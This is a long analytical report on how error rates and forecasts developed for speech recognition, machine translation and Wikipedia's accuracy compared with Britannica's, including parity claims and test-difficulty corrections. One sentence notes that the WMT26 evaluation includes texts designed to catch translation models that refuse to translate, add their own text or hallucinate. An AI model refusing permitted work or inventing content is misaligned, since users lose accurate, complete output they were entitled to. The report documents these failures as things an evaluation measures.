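For 2015, the forecast of constant proportional decline was too low by a factor of 4.6, and the forecast of no change was too high by a factor of 2.4. In percentage points, the forecast of no change was further off, missing by 11.3 points compared with 6.3 for constant proportional decline. The forecast of a decline to the human baseline was the closest of the three by either measure, though it was still too low.

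The forecast of no change was easily the most accurate of the three for 2010. Someone who checked them that year would have concluded that the pessimists were right, but would have had to reverse that judgement five years later.

The exact match for 2021 is partly luck. Later measurements put the human error rate on this test above 5%, and mistakes in the answer key account for much of the measured 4.3%.

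The change of test between 1995 and 2000 may have exaggerated the early decline, but it is unlikely to explain the whole miss. If the error rate had fallen by the same percentage each year from 1995 to 2015, reaching 19.3% in 2000 and 8.0% in 2015, the 1995 reading would have had to be about 26% instead of 43%. Slower progress is the simpler explanation. From 2000 to 2015 the error rate fell by an average of 5.7% a year, less than half the earlier pace.

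A forecaster in 2004 who used only the error rates for 2000 and 2004 would have predicted 7.9% for 2015, which is almost exactly right. The same forecast gives 10.6% for 2010, when the actual rate was still around 15%. The average pace held over the whole period only because a new method made up for the years of slow progress, which the data available in 2004 could not have shown.

### How many errors do people make?

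Xiong and colleagues traced the 4% baseline to Lippmann, who had cited only a "personal communication" for it, so they measured the human error rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and they added the 2000 test set to one batch without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. The error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome.

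IBM got lower figures with more effort. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) used three transcribers IBM had chosen for their past work, and a fourth person to check all three transcripts. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. The other two had 5.2% and 5.6% on Switchboard.

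In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) point out that IBM chose its best transcriber by looking at the test results, and that IBM's transcribers could hear whole conversations while Microsoft's heard separate snippets. More transcribers, or transcribers who could discuss hard passages, would probably do better still. So the human baseline depends on how much work goes into the transcription.

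People also disagree about what the speakers said. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) reports that, on a similar set of calls from 2003, careful transcribers differed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick transcribers on 9.6%. Casual speech is full of unclear words, some of which can't be transcribed with certainty. A recogniser with an error rate much below 4% on such speech is partly learning the habits of the people who wrote the reference transcript.

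### The 2016 parity claim

Xiong and colleagues announced that their system had reached human parity. Its error rate on the Switchboard test was 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for human transcribers. On 21,400 words, that is a difference of about 21 errors. Stolcke and Droppo, who had both worked on the system, found that the difference was not statistically significant.

Saon and colleagues objected that careful transcribers have error rates below 5.9%. By their measurements, machines were close to people on Switchboard, but on CallHome their own system had an error rate of 10.3%, compared with 6.8% for their best transcriber. They called parity there "a distant dream". Four years later, Tüske and colleagues reached an error rate of 6.8% on CallHome.

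They also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, so a system could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by looking at the other four speakers separately. The machine's error rate was 7.5% for those four and 5.9% for the rest. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, showed nearly the same gap, with 7.7% and 6.0%. The four speakers were probably just harder to understand, though four people are too few to be sure.

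People and machines made similar mistakes. Their errors were mostly on short words such as "it" and "and", and both struggled with the same speakers. At a conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had written. They were right in 188 of 353 tries (53%), about what guessing would give. The clearest difference was that the machine often confused "uh", which signals that a speaker wants to go on, with "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on.

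The research system therefore matched only ordinary commercial transcription of one kind of call, not the best human transcription of the time.

### Errors in the answer key

Faria, Janin and colleagues re-examined the 4.3% record in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), for which they hired a linguist to correct the reference transcripts. Most corrections undid an automatic step that had expanded every contraction, such as "I'm" into "I am", whatever the speaker had said. With the new transcripts and slightly more lenient scoring, the error rate of IBM's 2021 system fell from 4.3% to 2.3%.

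So nearly half of the measured errors came from the test, which also made progress look smaller than it was. If the test added the same two percentage points to IBM's 5.5% error rate from 2017, the true rate fell by a third, from about 3.5% to 2.3%, while the published rate fell by about a fifth.

Faria and colleagues also tested four commercial recognisers, which had error rates between 4.5% and 9.7%. Two human transcription services that labelled the speakers had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%. By early 2022, the best commercial recogniser was about as accurate as paid transcribers on these calls, and it cost roughly 3 cents a minute instead of $1.25 or more.

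### Error rates in ordinary use

Switchboard covers only one way of speaking. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) tested a freely available recogniser on spontaneous speech by young men from Britain. The recogniser got most words right for most speakers, but every transcript contained some substantial errors. About 60% of the errors were wrong words, most often in place of pronouns, which people tend to pronounce weakly in casual speech.

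The averages hide differences between groups of speakers. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues compared recognisers from five large companies and found much higher error rates for African American speakers than for white speakers, as *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) recounts. The gap has not closed. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* linked errors to how people in the Pacific Northwest pronounce vowels and found the largest effects for African American speakers in every system it tested. It attributes the errors mainly to pronunciation and less to vocabulary and grammar, which suggests that training on more varied voices would help. Recognisers also do consistently worse for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

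Some of the most harmful errors barely affect the word error rate. In tests of dictation software, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that one product, Deepgram, got names right 9.7 percentage points less often than other words. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so this added 0.2 points to the word error rate. Much of the gap came from messages whispered or recorded next to a fan, and it was not clearly present in quiet recordings.

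Street names are harder still. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. The 15 recognisers tested got an average of 44% of the street names wrong. That average includes several small or older models, so it overstates how often the best products fail. It is also not comparable with a word error rate, because it is a percentage of street names rather than of all words. Whisper-Large, a recogniser from OpenAI, had a word error rate of 14% on these recordings and got 27% of the street names wrong.

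Accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for those with other primary languages. Zhou and colleagues looked up the streets transcribed by one of the smaller recognisers on a map. A taxi would have ended up an average of 1.26 miles from the right place for the first group and 2.4 miles for the second.

A short phrase gives the language model little context, which is one likely reason for these errors. But missing context doesn't explain all of them, since average accuracy was still only 76% when Zhou and colleagues gave some of the models the full list of 29 names in advance. Training on fewer than 1,000 artificial recordings of street names in varied accents raised accuracy for speakers with other primary languages by nearly 60% relative to the starting level. Such a large improvement from so little data shows that the original error rate was far above the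 lowest achievable.

Newer recognisers can have lower error rates but also invent text. Many write the transcript one piece at a time, much as a language model does, and may produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) cites a 2024 paper, *Careless Whisper*, on the harm this can do. Ten invented words in a transcript of 5,000 add only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, but they could put a false statement into a medical record. Older recognisers mostly produced wrong words that sounded like the right ones, which made many of their mistakes easier to spot.

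### Hannun's forecasts for 2030

*The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, August 2021) contains nine forecasts. Hannun, who had worked on neural recognisers, expected general accuracy to improve less than it had in the previous decade. Some of the forecasts can already be judged, four years before 2030.

Hannun predicted that researchers would stop publishing papers whose main result is a slightly lower word error rate on a standard test. This looks largely right, since the 2026 studies of street names, dictation and dialects all examine which errors remain and whom they affect. His reasoning also holds up. Machines had beaten the published human error rates on two common tests, yet people still understood speech better in most settings, so the tests had stopped measuring what users needed.

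The forecast that machines would do 99% of transcription by 2030 is plausible given the difference in price, but that difference does not show how much of the work machines have already taken over. Hannun also expected most recognition to run on the user's own device, for privacy and speed, but more accurate models are still harder to run there. In the street-name test, Whisper-Large got about 73% of names right and the much smaller Whisper-Base just over 50%, but the large model was about seven times slower and used ten times the memory.

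Personalised recognisers were another of the nine. In an experiment Hannun cited, giving a recogniser access to the user's contact list raised the share of names it found from 2.4% to 73.5%. Some products now let customers add their own vocabulary, but recognisers that adapt deeply to each user are not yet standard.

The forecast about voice assistants has proved the least accurate. Hannun reasonably thought that speech recognition was no longer what held them back, but also expected their ability to hold a conversation and answer questions on many subjects to improve only incrementally. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and language models soon did both far better than the assistants of 2021. Hannun had extrapolated from the methods of the day, as Fortner had in 2010, and in both cases a new method arrived within about two years.

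## Machine translation: harder tests and disputed human parity

Machine translation reached a wide public on 7 January 1954, when an IBM computer in New York translated Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. One of the people behind the demonstration predicted that machines might translate important kinds of text within five years. In 1966 a government committee found that there was no useful machine translation and no predictable prospect of any. Machines now rank above professional translators in some comparisons, but researchers have argued since 2018 about what such comparisons prove.

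Translation errors are harder to count than transcription errors because a written sentence has many correct translations, while a spoken one has more or less one correct transcript. Most of the evidence therefore consists of scores and rankings from judges rather than true error rates.

### Six rules and 250 words

Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes how the program worked. It had a dictionary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately, and six rules for choosing between meanings and ordering words. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three numeric codes. The word "ugla" shows what the codes did:

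1. The computer splits the word into the stem "ugl-", which can mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending "-a".
2. A code on the stem makes the computer check the next entry for the number 221 or 222. The ending has 222, so the computer takes the second meaning, "angle".
3. A code on the ending makes the computer look back for the number 23. The stem lacks it, so the computer translates the ending as "of" and puts it first, which gives "of angle".

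An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech" almost at once. The *Christian Science Monitor* quoted Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown University's side of the project, as saying that machine translation in important areas of several languages might be a fact in "five, perhaps three, years".

Dostert's team had picked the sixty or so sentences itself, most of them about organic chemistry, and had built the dictionary and rules to handle them. The demonstration therefore gave no estimate of how often the program would fail on Russian sentences the team had not chosen. Another reported forecast was that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, or only about 17 times the rules for 80 times the vocabulary. But the right meaning of a word often depends on a distant part of the sentence or on knowledge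 of the subject, and the six rules looked only at neighbouring words. Neil Macdonald, who wrote one of the more detailed reports at the time, compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk and warned that a vast amount of work remained.

### The ALPAC report

The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for machine translation research over the next decade. In 1964 their joint group set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine the results, and its report came out in November 1966.

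Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, reviews the committee's evidence. Unedited machine translations were mostly decipherable but sometimes wrong, and an experiment by the psychologist John Carroll suggested that they took about twice as long to read as good human ones. Counting the readers' time, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. The edited machine translations that the Georgetown project produced in 1962 took slightly longer than ordinary translations and cost more. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division needed 109 days to process a document with its machine system, while outside contractors took at least 65. There was also no shortage of translators; one government service used only about 300 of its 4,000 contractors in an average month.

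The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation." According to Hutchins, this ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and persuaded the public and many scientists that the technology had failed. He also corrects parts of the popular account, noting that projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s and that Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. The $20 million that ALPAC said the government had spent included much other work, and Hutchins puts the real figure nearer $12–13 million.

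Some of the committee's comparisons were unfair. It printed recent translations of general scientific text beside sentences from 1954 and remarked that the older ones read better, although the 1954 program could translate little beyond those sentences. In a trial with 22 translators, eight found editing machine output harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the committee quoted at length one who disliked it.

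ALPAC was right about the machines of 1966, and it sensibly judged them by their cost compared with human translation. But it considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian, and a commercial user with other needs could have reached a different conclusion. One of the four systems it sampled was probably a forerunner of Systran, which both the Air Force and the European Commission were using by the late 1970s.

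The case also shows that a forecast can affect the error rate it predicts. If funders expect no improvement and stop paying for research, errors are less likely to fall. Nobody knows how much another twenty years of funding would have achieved, so the slow progress after 1966 is only weak evidence that the pessimists understood the technology.

### From rules to language models

Later rule-based systems had far larger dictionaries and analysed the grammar of whole sentences. They typically made errors on things the linguists had not foreseen, such as an idiom, an unusual construction, or a word whose meaning no rule could determine. Adding a rule to correct one sentence could introduce an error in another.

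Around 1990, researchers at IBM replaced the hand-written rules with statistics. Their program learned from large collections of texts that people had already translated, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. To translate a French sentence *f*, it searched for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

*P*(*f* | *e*) × *P*(*e*)

The first factor measures how well the two sentences match in meaning, and the second measures how likely the English sentence is on its own. Older speech recognisers use nearly the same formula. Statistical systems were much better at picking the usual translation of a common word or phrase. But they assembled sentences from pieces a few words long, so they often put a German verb in the wrong place or lost the agreement between a subject and a distant verb.

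Neural systems took over from statistical ones in about 2016. A neural network processes the whole sentence and then produces the translation one word or piece of a word at a time, each based on the source and everything produced so far. Bentivogli and colleagues (2016) compared the two methods on talks translated from English into German. The neural system made about half as many word-order errors as the best statistical one, but only 17% fewer errors in word choice. Some errors also became harder to notice, because a neural system could leave out or invent a clause and still produce a smooth sentence.

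Language models also write translations piece by piece, but they have learned from a much wider range of text and can take in a long document at once. This helps them keep names and pronouns consistent, and they can follow instructions about tone or terminology. They also make new kinds of error. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes test texts designed to catch models that refuse to translate, add text of their own, or hallucinate.

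### Correcting for harder tests

In WMT, the field's annual evaluation, every entrant translates the same new texts and people judge the results. Using new texts prevents entrants from preparing for the test, but it also means that a higher score than the previous year's may only reflect easier texts.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, separated improvement in the systems from changes in the difficulty of the test texts. They took the translations by the best WMT systems of 2007 and 2012 for seven European language pairs, then had a single later system translate the texts from both years. Because the system was the same, any difference between its two scores had to come from the texts.

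Nearly a thousand online workers rated the translations from 0 to 100. For adequacy, they judged whether a translation expressed the same meaning as a human reference translation. For fluency, they saw only the translation. Graham and colleagues added deliberately damaged translations and discarded the ratings of workers who did not score them lower, which left about 140,000 of 220,000 ratings.

| | Adequacy | Fluency |
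| --- | --- | --- |
| Best 2007 system, 2007 texts | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| Best 2012 system, 2012 texts | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Raw gain | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Later system, 2007 texts | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| Later system, 2012 texts | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| Added difficulty in 2012 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Corrected gain | 10.3 | 10.4 |

The raw scores showed only a fifth of the progress in adequacy. For Spanish to English, the raw adequacy score fell by 3.3 points, but the corrected score rose by 7.8. Czech to English improved most, by 20.6 points in adequacy and 22.1 in fluency.

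English-to-German translation hardly improved. The best system's fluency score rose by 1.8 points, but the later system also scored 1.8 points higher on the 2012 texts than on the 2007 ones, so the corrected gain was zero. Adequacy rose by 2.9 points after correction, but the uncorrected score did not change. German word order was a known weakness of statistical systems, and Bentivogli and colleagues later measured the large drop in word-order errors in English-to-German translation.

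The correction assumes that the later system was equally unfamiliar with both sets of texts, but WMT publishes its old tests, and developers may train on them. A system trained on the 2007 texts would make them look easier than they were, which would inflate the corrected gain. The Czech results give some reason to suspect this. On BLEU, an automatic score for overlap with a reference translation, the later system got 52.3 on the 2007 texts and 25.0 on the 2012 texts. That gap was 27 points, compared with 7 to 13 for the other three languages translated into English.

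Even so, the correction changes any forecast a great deal. Suppose a forecaster in 2012 had treated the gap between the adequacy score and a perfect 100 as the remaining error. In the raw scores, the gap shrinks from 46 to 44 points in five years, a pace that would halve it in about 78 years. After correction, the 2007 system would have scored 45.7 on the 2012 texts, so the gap shrinks from 54.3 to 44 points, which would halve it in about 16 years. These gaps are not real error rates, since judges seldom give 100 even to good translations. But a forecaster who overlooked the harder test would have underestimated the pace of improvement almost fivefold.

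### Microsoft's 2018 parity claim

In March 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their neural system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. The company had made the same claim for speech recognition two years earlier. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between judges' scores for machine and human translations. This standard is lenient because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference. The judges were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time against the Chinese.

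Two groups re-examined the same translations within months. Toral and colleagues (2018) checked the original language of the Chinese test sentences. About half came from articles first written in English and translated into Chinese for WMT, so the machine was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep traces of the first language. They found no significant difference between the machine and human translations of these articles, but the human translations were better for articles first written in Chinese, which are what a real user would want to read in English. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human and machine translations apart.

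Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested whether it mattered that Microsoft's judges had seen isolated sentences. They used only articles first written in Chinese and asked professional translators which of two English versions they preferred. Some comparisons showed a single sentence and others a whole article.

| What the judges saw | Question | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
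| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sentences | Adequacy | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole articles | Adequacy | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Single sentences | Fluency | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Whole articles | Fluency | 22% | 29% | 50% |

In adequacy ratings, the machine's lead on single sentences was small enough to be chance, while the human lead on whole articles was statistically significant. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could give one organisation two different names in the same article, an error that a judge who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice.

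The professionals preferred the human version for fluency even when they judged one sentence at a time. So the parity claim held only for a particular combination of judges, texts and presentation. That was still remarkable for a technology whose English-to-German fluency had shown no improvement between 2007 and 2012. The objections also pointed to specific weaknesses that developers could work on.

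### Human translations lose their lead

WMT also has people judge the human reference translations, usually without telling them which ones are human. *REBEAL* (2026) collected the results of WMT's most detailed evaluations, in which experts mark each error and its severity. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the two human translations from English into German came 6th and 9th out of 19 entries, the one from English into Spanish 8th out of 15, and the one from Japanese into Chinese 2nd out of 15.

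The exception in the earlier years was Chinese to English in 2023, where the human translation came 12th out of 16. The human translation from English into German came first that year. The Chinese texts probably went to a weak translator, which would partly explain the ranking, since machines are unlikely to have been so much better at one pair than the other. A human baseline with only one or two translations per text is a small sample of human translation, just as the test texts are a sample of possible texts.

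The results also depend on how judges score translations. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that machines now beat the human reference on accuracy, but that different scoring methods rank the systems differently. A translator who rewrites a sentence to read well may lose accuracy points that a literal translation would keep.

The organisers have tried to keep the tests difficult. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) subtitled their report on the 2024 evaluation "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a method the organisers developed for selecting texts that would be hard for systems to translate. They evaluated 60 systems, including 24 language models and online services that they ran themselves, and had people judge translations in about half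 of the 30 language pairs. The judges were professionals who saw whole documents, which meets two of the objections to Microsoft's study. Human translations were in the top group for 6 of 15 language pairs, where the top group means the best entries and those the judges could not clearly separate from them.

This means it had become hard to argue, for many languages, that machines only do well on easy sentences, which is a common defence of human superiority. It does not mean that machines were better than translators in general for the other nine pairs. The 2025 scores also can't be compared directly with those of earlier years, because the organisers chose the texts for their difficulty. To extend the trend that Graham and colleagues measured, the same judges would have to score a single system on both the old and new texts.

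### The 2026 evaluation

WMT changed its method again for 2026 and presented the findings in Budapest in late October. WMT (2026) announced 23 translation directions, including new ones into Kazakh, Northern Sámi and two small languages of Italy, Ligurian and Ladin. It planned a contrastive evaluation, in which judges compare several translations of the same text. People were to judge nearly every system, whereas in earlier years automatic scores had eliminated the weaker ones first. Each text also came with instructions, such as to use a formal tone or particular terms, and ignoring them counted as a translation error. A system could therefore have more errors marked against it than a year earlier, even if its translations were the same.

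The human baseline changed as well. The organisers encouraged translators to start from machine output and correct it, and they planned no human reference for many language pairs. In the companion task for automatic graders, WMT warned entrants that any references would be edited machine translations or translations selected by a program. This probably gives better references, but comparing a system's output with an edited machine translation does not show whether the system matches a person working alone.

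A ranking by Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, suggests how much the change could matter. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from 2025, mark errors in the translations before WMT released the human judgements. In a field of about 30 entries, edited translations had an average rank of 1.3 across the six language pairs that included them, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3 across seven pairs.

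Kim and colleagues suggest that editing may produce more polished text, or that a language model may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the source. Their ranking can't show which explanation is right, and it looks unreliable for the smallest languages. GPT OSS 120B, a freely available model with an average rank of 18.4, came first for Ladin, ahead of every leading system and the human translator. It is more plausible that the grader judged Ladin poorly than that this model translated it best.

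AI graders agree fairly well with people on larger languages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, cites the official comparison of automatic scores with WMT's human judgements for eight translation directions. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, scored 0.92 for agreement on which of two systems is better and 0.74 for agreement on individual passages, where 1 is perfect. An older automatic score that only counts matching characters got 0.89 and 0.60. The older method was therefore nearly as good at ranking whole systems, and the main advantage of AI graders was in judging individual passages.

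Human judges are noisy too. Tencent had ten annotators with English degrees score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points on average. When asked, in effect, which of two translations was better, the annotators agreed with a panel of experts only 54.7% of the time, while Tencent's AI grader agreed with the panel 59.9% of the time. With judges this inconsistent, a difference of one or two points between a good machine and a good translator means little unless it comes from a very large sample.

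### Error rates on everyday texts

Highly ranked translation systems can still make frequent errors. Tencent had AI graders check its previous translation model on 5,000 texts from real use, spread evenly over ten fields. They found at least one inaccuracy in 56.0% of the translations and an omission or addition in 21.2%. These rates are per translation, not per sentence, and the graders also make mistakes. The new model, released later in 2026, reduced the share of translations with omissions or additions by 74%, to about 5.5%, and the share with mistranslations by 43%.

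Omissions therefore fell faster than wrong meanings. One possible reason is that missing sentences are easy to detect automatically, so developers can train a model not to omit them, while choosing the right meaning may require knowledge of the subject.

### Languages with few translated texts

Statistical and neural systems learn from existing text, so they have always been worst at languages with little of it. Tencent compared many systems on translation to and from English, using 33 mostly well-resourced languages and 64 with fewer resources. Two language models scored each translation from 0 to 100.

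| System | 33 languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent's previous model, small version | 82.8 | 26.9 |
| Tencent's previous model, large version | 92.1 | 67.8 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Tencent's new model, large version | 94.8 | 92.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |

The gap is large for older and smaller systems and has nearly closed for the best ones. Tencent's large model gained 25 points on the poorly resourced languages in one generation without getting bigger. The previous version officially covered only 38 languages, and the new one covers 102. As with San Francisco street names in speech recognition, the high early error rate reflected the system's training data and left much room for improvement.

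The gap may be larger than one or two points. A different AI grader put it at about four points for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Tencent's new model. On translation between Mandarin and five other languages used in China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, the two grading methods gave GPT-6.1 Sol 92 and 72, so at least one of them is unreliable for those languages. One of Tencent's two graders, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the translators tested, and it got the highest average score from the two graders. The test sentences have been public since 2022, so some models may have seen them in training.

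The 64 languages are also a favourable sample. They come from a test set that covers about 200 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak. Most of the rest have no standard test, and many have too little written text to make one.

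## Wikipedia and Britannica: errors found and corrected by people

Speech recognition and machine translation improved most when engineers replaced the underlying method. Wikipedia, which started in 2001, still works much as it did then, and its reliability depends on how fast people add errors and others remove them.

Wikipedia's early mistakes led to both pessimistic and optimistic forecasts. In 2004 Robert McHenry, a former editor of Encyclopædia Britannica, argued that an encyclopedia anyone could edit could never ensure its reliability. *Seven Wikipedia Fallacies*, a 2006 post on the blog Laboratorium, replied to such critics that if Wikipedia kept up its pace, it would be the most comprehensive and useful reference work ever within a decade. The post also warned that Wikipedia's improvement was "hardly monotonic".

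### Errors in and errors out

Errors enter Wikipedia when someone adds new text and gets a fact wrong, when a vandal damages an article on purpose, or when a true statement goes out of date. They leave when a reader corrects them, when an editor who is checking recent changes notices them, or when an automated program, known as a bot, undoes or flags them. If both flows are steady, the number of errors in the encyclopedia at any moment is

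*N* = *λT*

where *λ* is the number of errors that enter each day and *T* is the average number of days an error lasts. With 100 new errors a day and an average life of 30 days, the encyclopedia always contains about 3,000 errors. Halving either number halves the total. The total never reaches zero while errors keep coming in, which is why the reliability growth models used for aircraft parts, where repairs gradually use up a stock of faults, fit Wikipedia poorly.

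*T* is an average, and a few long-lived errors can dominate it. Suppose that 90 of the 100 errors added each day last an hour and the other 10 last 1,000 days. At any moment, the encyclopedia then contains about 4 of the short-lived errors and 10,000 of the long-lived ones. Someone who timed the removal of vandalism would see quick corrections but miss nearly all the errors present.

If Wikipedia doubles in size and the number of errors stays the same, its error rate per article halves.

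### Nature's comparison of 2005

The best-known comparison of errors in Wikipedia and Britannica is *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, published in the journal Nature in December 2005. Nature's reporters took articles on the same scientific subjects from both encyclopedias' websites and sent each pair to an expert, without saying which article came from where. They asked the experts to look for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and received usable reviews for 42 of the 50 pairs.

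The Signpost's *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica*, in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, adds a count by article to the totals that Nature printed:

| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors of all kinds in 42 articles | 162 | 123 |
| Average per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors | 4 | 4 |
| Subjects on which it had fewer errors | 10 | 22 |
| Articles without any error | 4 | 2 |

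Britannica was more accurate in this sample, but the sample was small. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The eight serious errors are too few to support any comparison. The article on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev accounts for 19 of Wikipedia's errors and 8 of Britannica's.

Reagle (2005), in *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, found that subjects with many errors in one encyclopedia tended to have many in the other (a correlation of 0.574). Some subjects may be harder to write about, or some reviewers may have been stricter. Either way, it made sense to give both articles on a subject to the same reviewer.

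The figures are errors per article, and a longer article has more room for errors. Nature had picked articles of similar length. Some Wikipedia editors tried to reconstruct the texts the reviewers had seen and concluded that Wikipedia's were longer, which would have meant fewer errors for the same amount of text. According to The Signpost, they were probably mistaken, because they had left out some of the material that Britannica's site treats as part of a single article. One of the editors tried to correct for this and still found some of the differences puzzling, so the argument from length remains unproven for 2005. Length would matter more today, since *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) cites evidence on American politics that English Wikipedia's articles are considerably longer than Britannica's.

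### Britannica's objections and Nature's reply

Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that Nature fully retract its comparison. It pointed out that some of the texts reviewed came from Britannica's yearbooks or its encyclopedia for students. The reviewer of the article on lipids had seen only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article and faulted it for omissions. For the aldol reaction in organic chemistry, Nature had joined passages from two articles with a sentence of its own. Nature had also accepted its reviewers' claims without checking them; one reviewer had objected to the correct spelling of the Italian town Crotone. Other "errors" were differences of opinion about what a general reader needs, such as whether an article on the Haber-Bosch process should print the chemical equation. Even by Nature's count, Wikipedia had a third more errors than Britannica,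 a difference Britannica did not consider close.

Nature replied that it had meant to compare what a visitor to each website would find, including yearbook articles. It had used summaries from both encyclopedias and had tried not to count omissions unavoidable in a summary. It conceded that the aldol text might have confused the reviewer, though two of the four errors found in it were clearly factual. Its main defence was that the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia each article came from, so their mistakes would have affected both equally.

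That defence is only partly right. If reviewers wrongly reported the same number of errors in each encyclopedia, the difference between the two counts would be unaffected, but the ratio would look smaller than it was. For example, if 40 of the errors on each side were the reviewers' own mistakes, the true counts would be 122 and 83, and Wikipedia would have 47% more errors instead of 32% more. Reviewers may also have guessed the source from the style, as several people suggested at the time. But removing only the errors that Britannica disputed would be unfair too, because Britannica's editors carefully checked the list of errors in their own articles and nobody with the same motive did so for Wikipedia.

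The study suggests that in late 2005, Wikipedia's articles on well-known scientific subjects had somewhat more errors than Britannica's, but not many times more. It provides little evidence about articles on history, living people or obscure subjects.

### Errors in a trusted reference

The dispute also produced unusually good evidence about Britannica's accuracy because the company, according to Nature, contested fewer than half of the 123 errors. That leaves at least 62 uncontested errors in 42 articles, or about 1.5 per article, in an encyclopedia with paid editors and expert contributors. Britannica said it had never claimed to be free of errors and had corrected the genuine ones.

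Some of the errors were simple. Britannica had described Mendeleev as the 17th child in his family. The reviewer thought he was the 13th, and Britannica replied that he might have been the 13th or the 14th, so its article was wrong either way. Michael Twidale, an information scientist, told Nature that people would be shocked by the number of errors in Britannica, and compared printed encyclopedias to 18-carat gold that people had taken for 24-carat.

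The reliability of print also depends on how many errors enter and how quickly they are corrected. Professional editors let fewer errors in, but a printed error lasts at least until the next printing, and it remains in the copies already sold. Scholarly literature has the same weakness. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes how Jaroslav Hlava wrote an article in Czech called "O úplavici" ("About dysentery"). A German abstract listed it under its title instead of his name, and a nonexistent Dr. Uplavici entered the literature.

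Britannica, the most trusted general encyclopedia in English, still had more than one error per article after more than two centuries of revision. A forecaster in 2005 who expected Wikipedia either to reach zero errors or to fail was therefore using the wrong standard.

### Planted errors

Several people have tried to measure correction times by putting false claims into Wikipedia. In 2004 Alexander Halavais, who taught communications at the State University of New York at Buffalo, slipped 13 errors into articles, including a false claim that a Disney film had won an Oscar. Wikipedia's editors removed all of them in less than three hours. Halavais had made every change from one account, so an editor who became suspicious of one could look up the rest.

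In *Wikipedia != Authoritative?*, a Slashdot user called Frozen North reported the opposite result from about the same time. The user added five errors to Wikipedia over five days, and all five were still there when the experiment ended.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus ran a more careful test in late 2007 by adding invented details about the lives and works of famous philosophers to Wikipedia. Magnus published the raw data, which cover 36 false claims, in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 of the claims and flagged 3 as doubtful. The other 18 remained, including a claim that Immanuel Kant's friends much admired his poetry.

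*48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) gives a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes, but only for the claims that somebody caught. Half of the 36 false claims survived the full two days, so the median for all of them is at least about 48 hours. Magnus had tried to make the changes hard to connect, but editors still caught 20–25% of them by tracing a suspicious user's other edits. An isolated false claim would probably survive longer.

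Gregory Kohs, a critic of Wikipedia, put false information into 30 articles and found that 63% of it lasted for weeks or months, according to Durusau's *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (2015).

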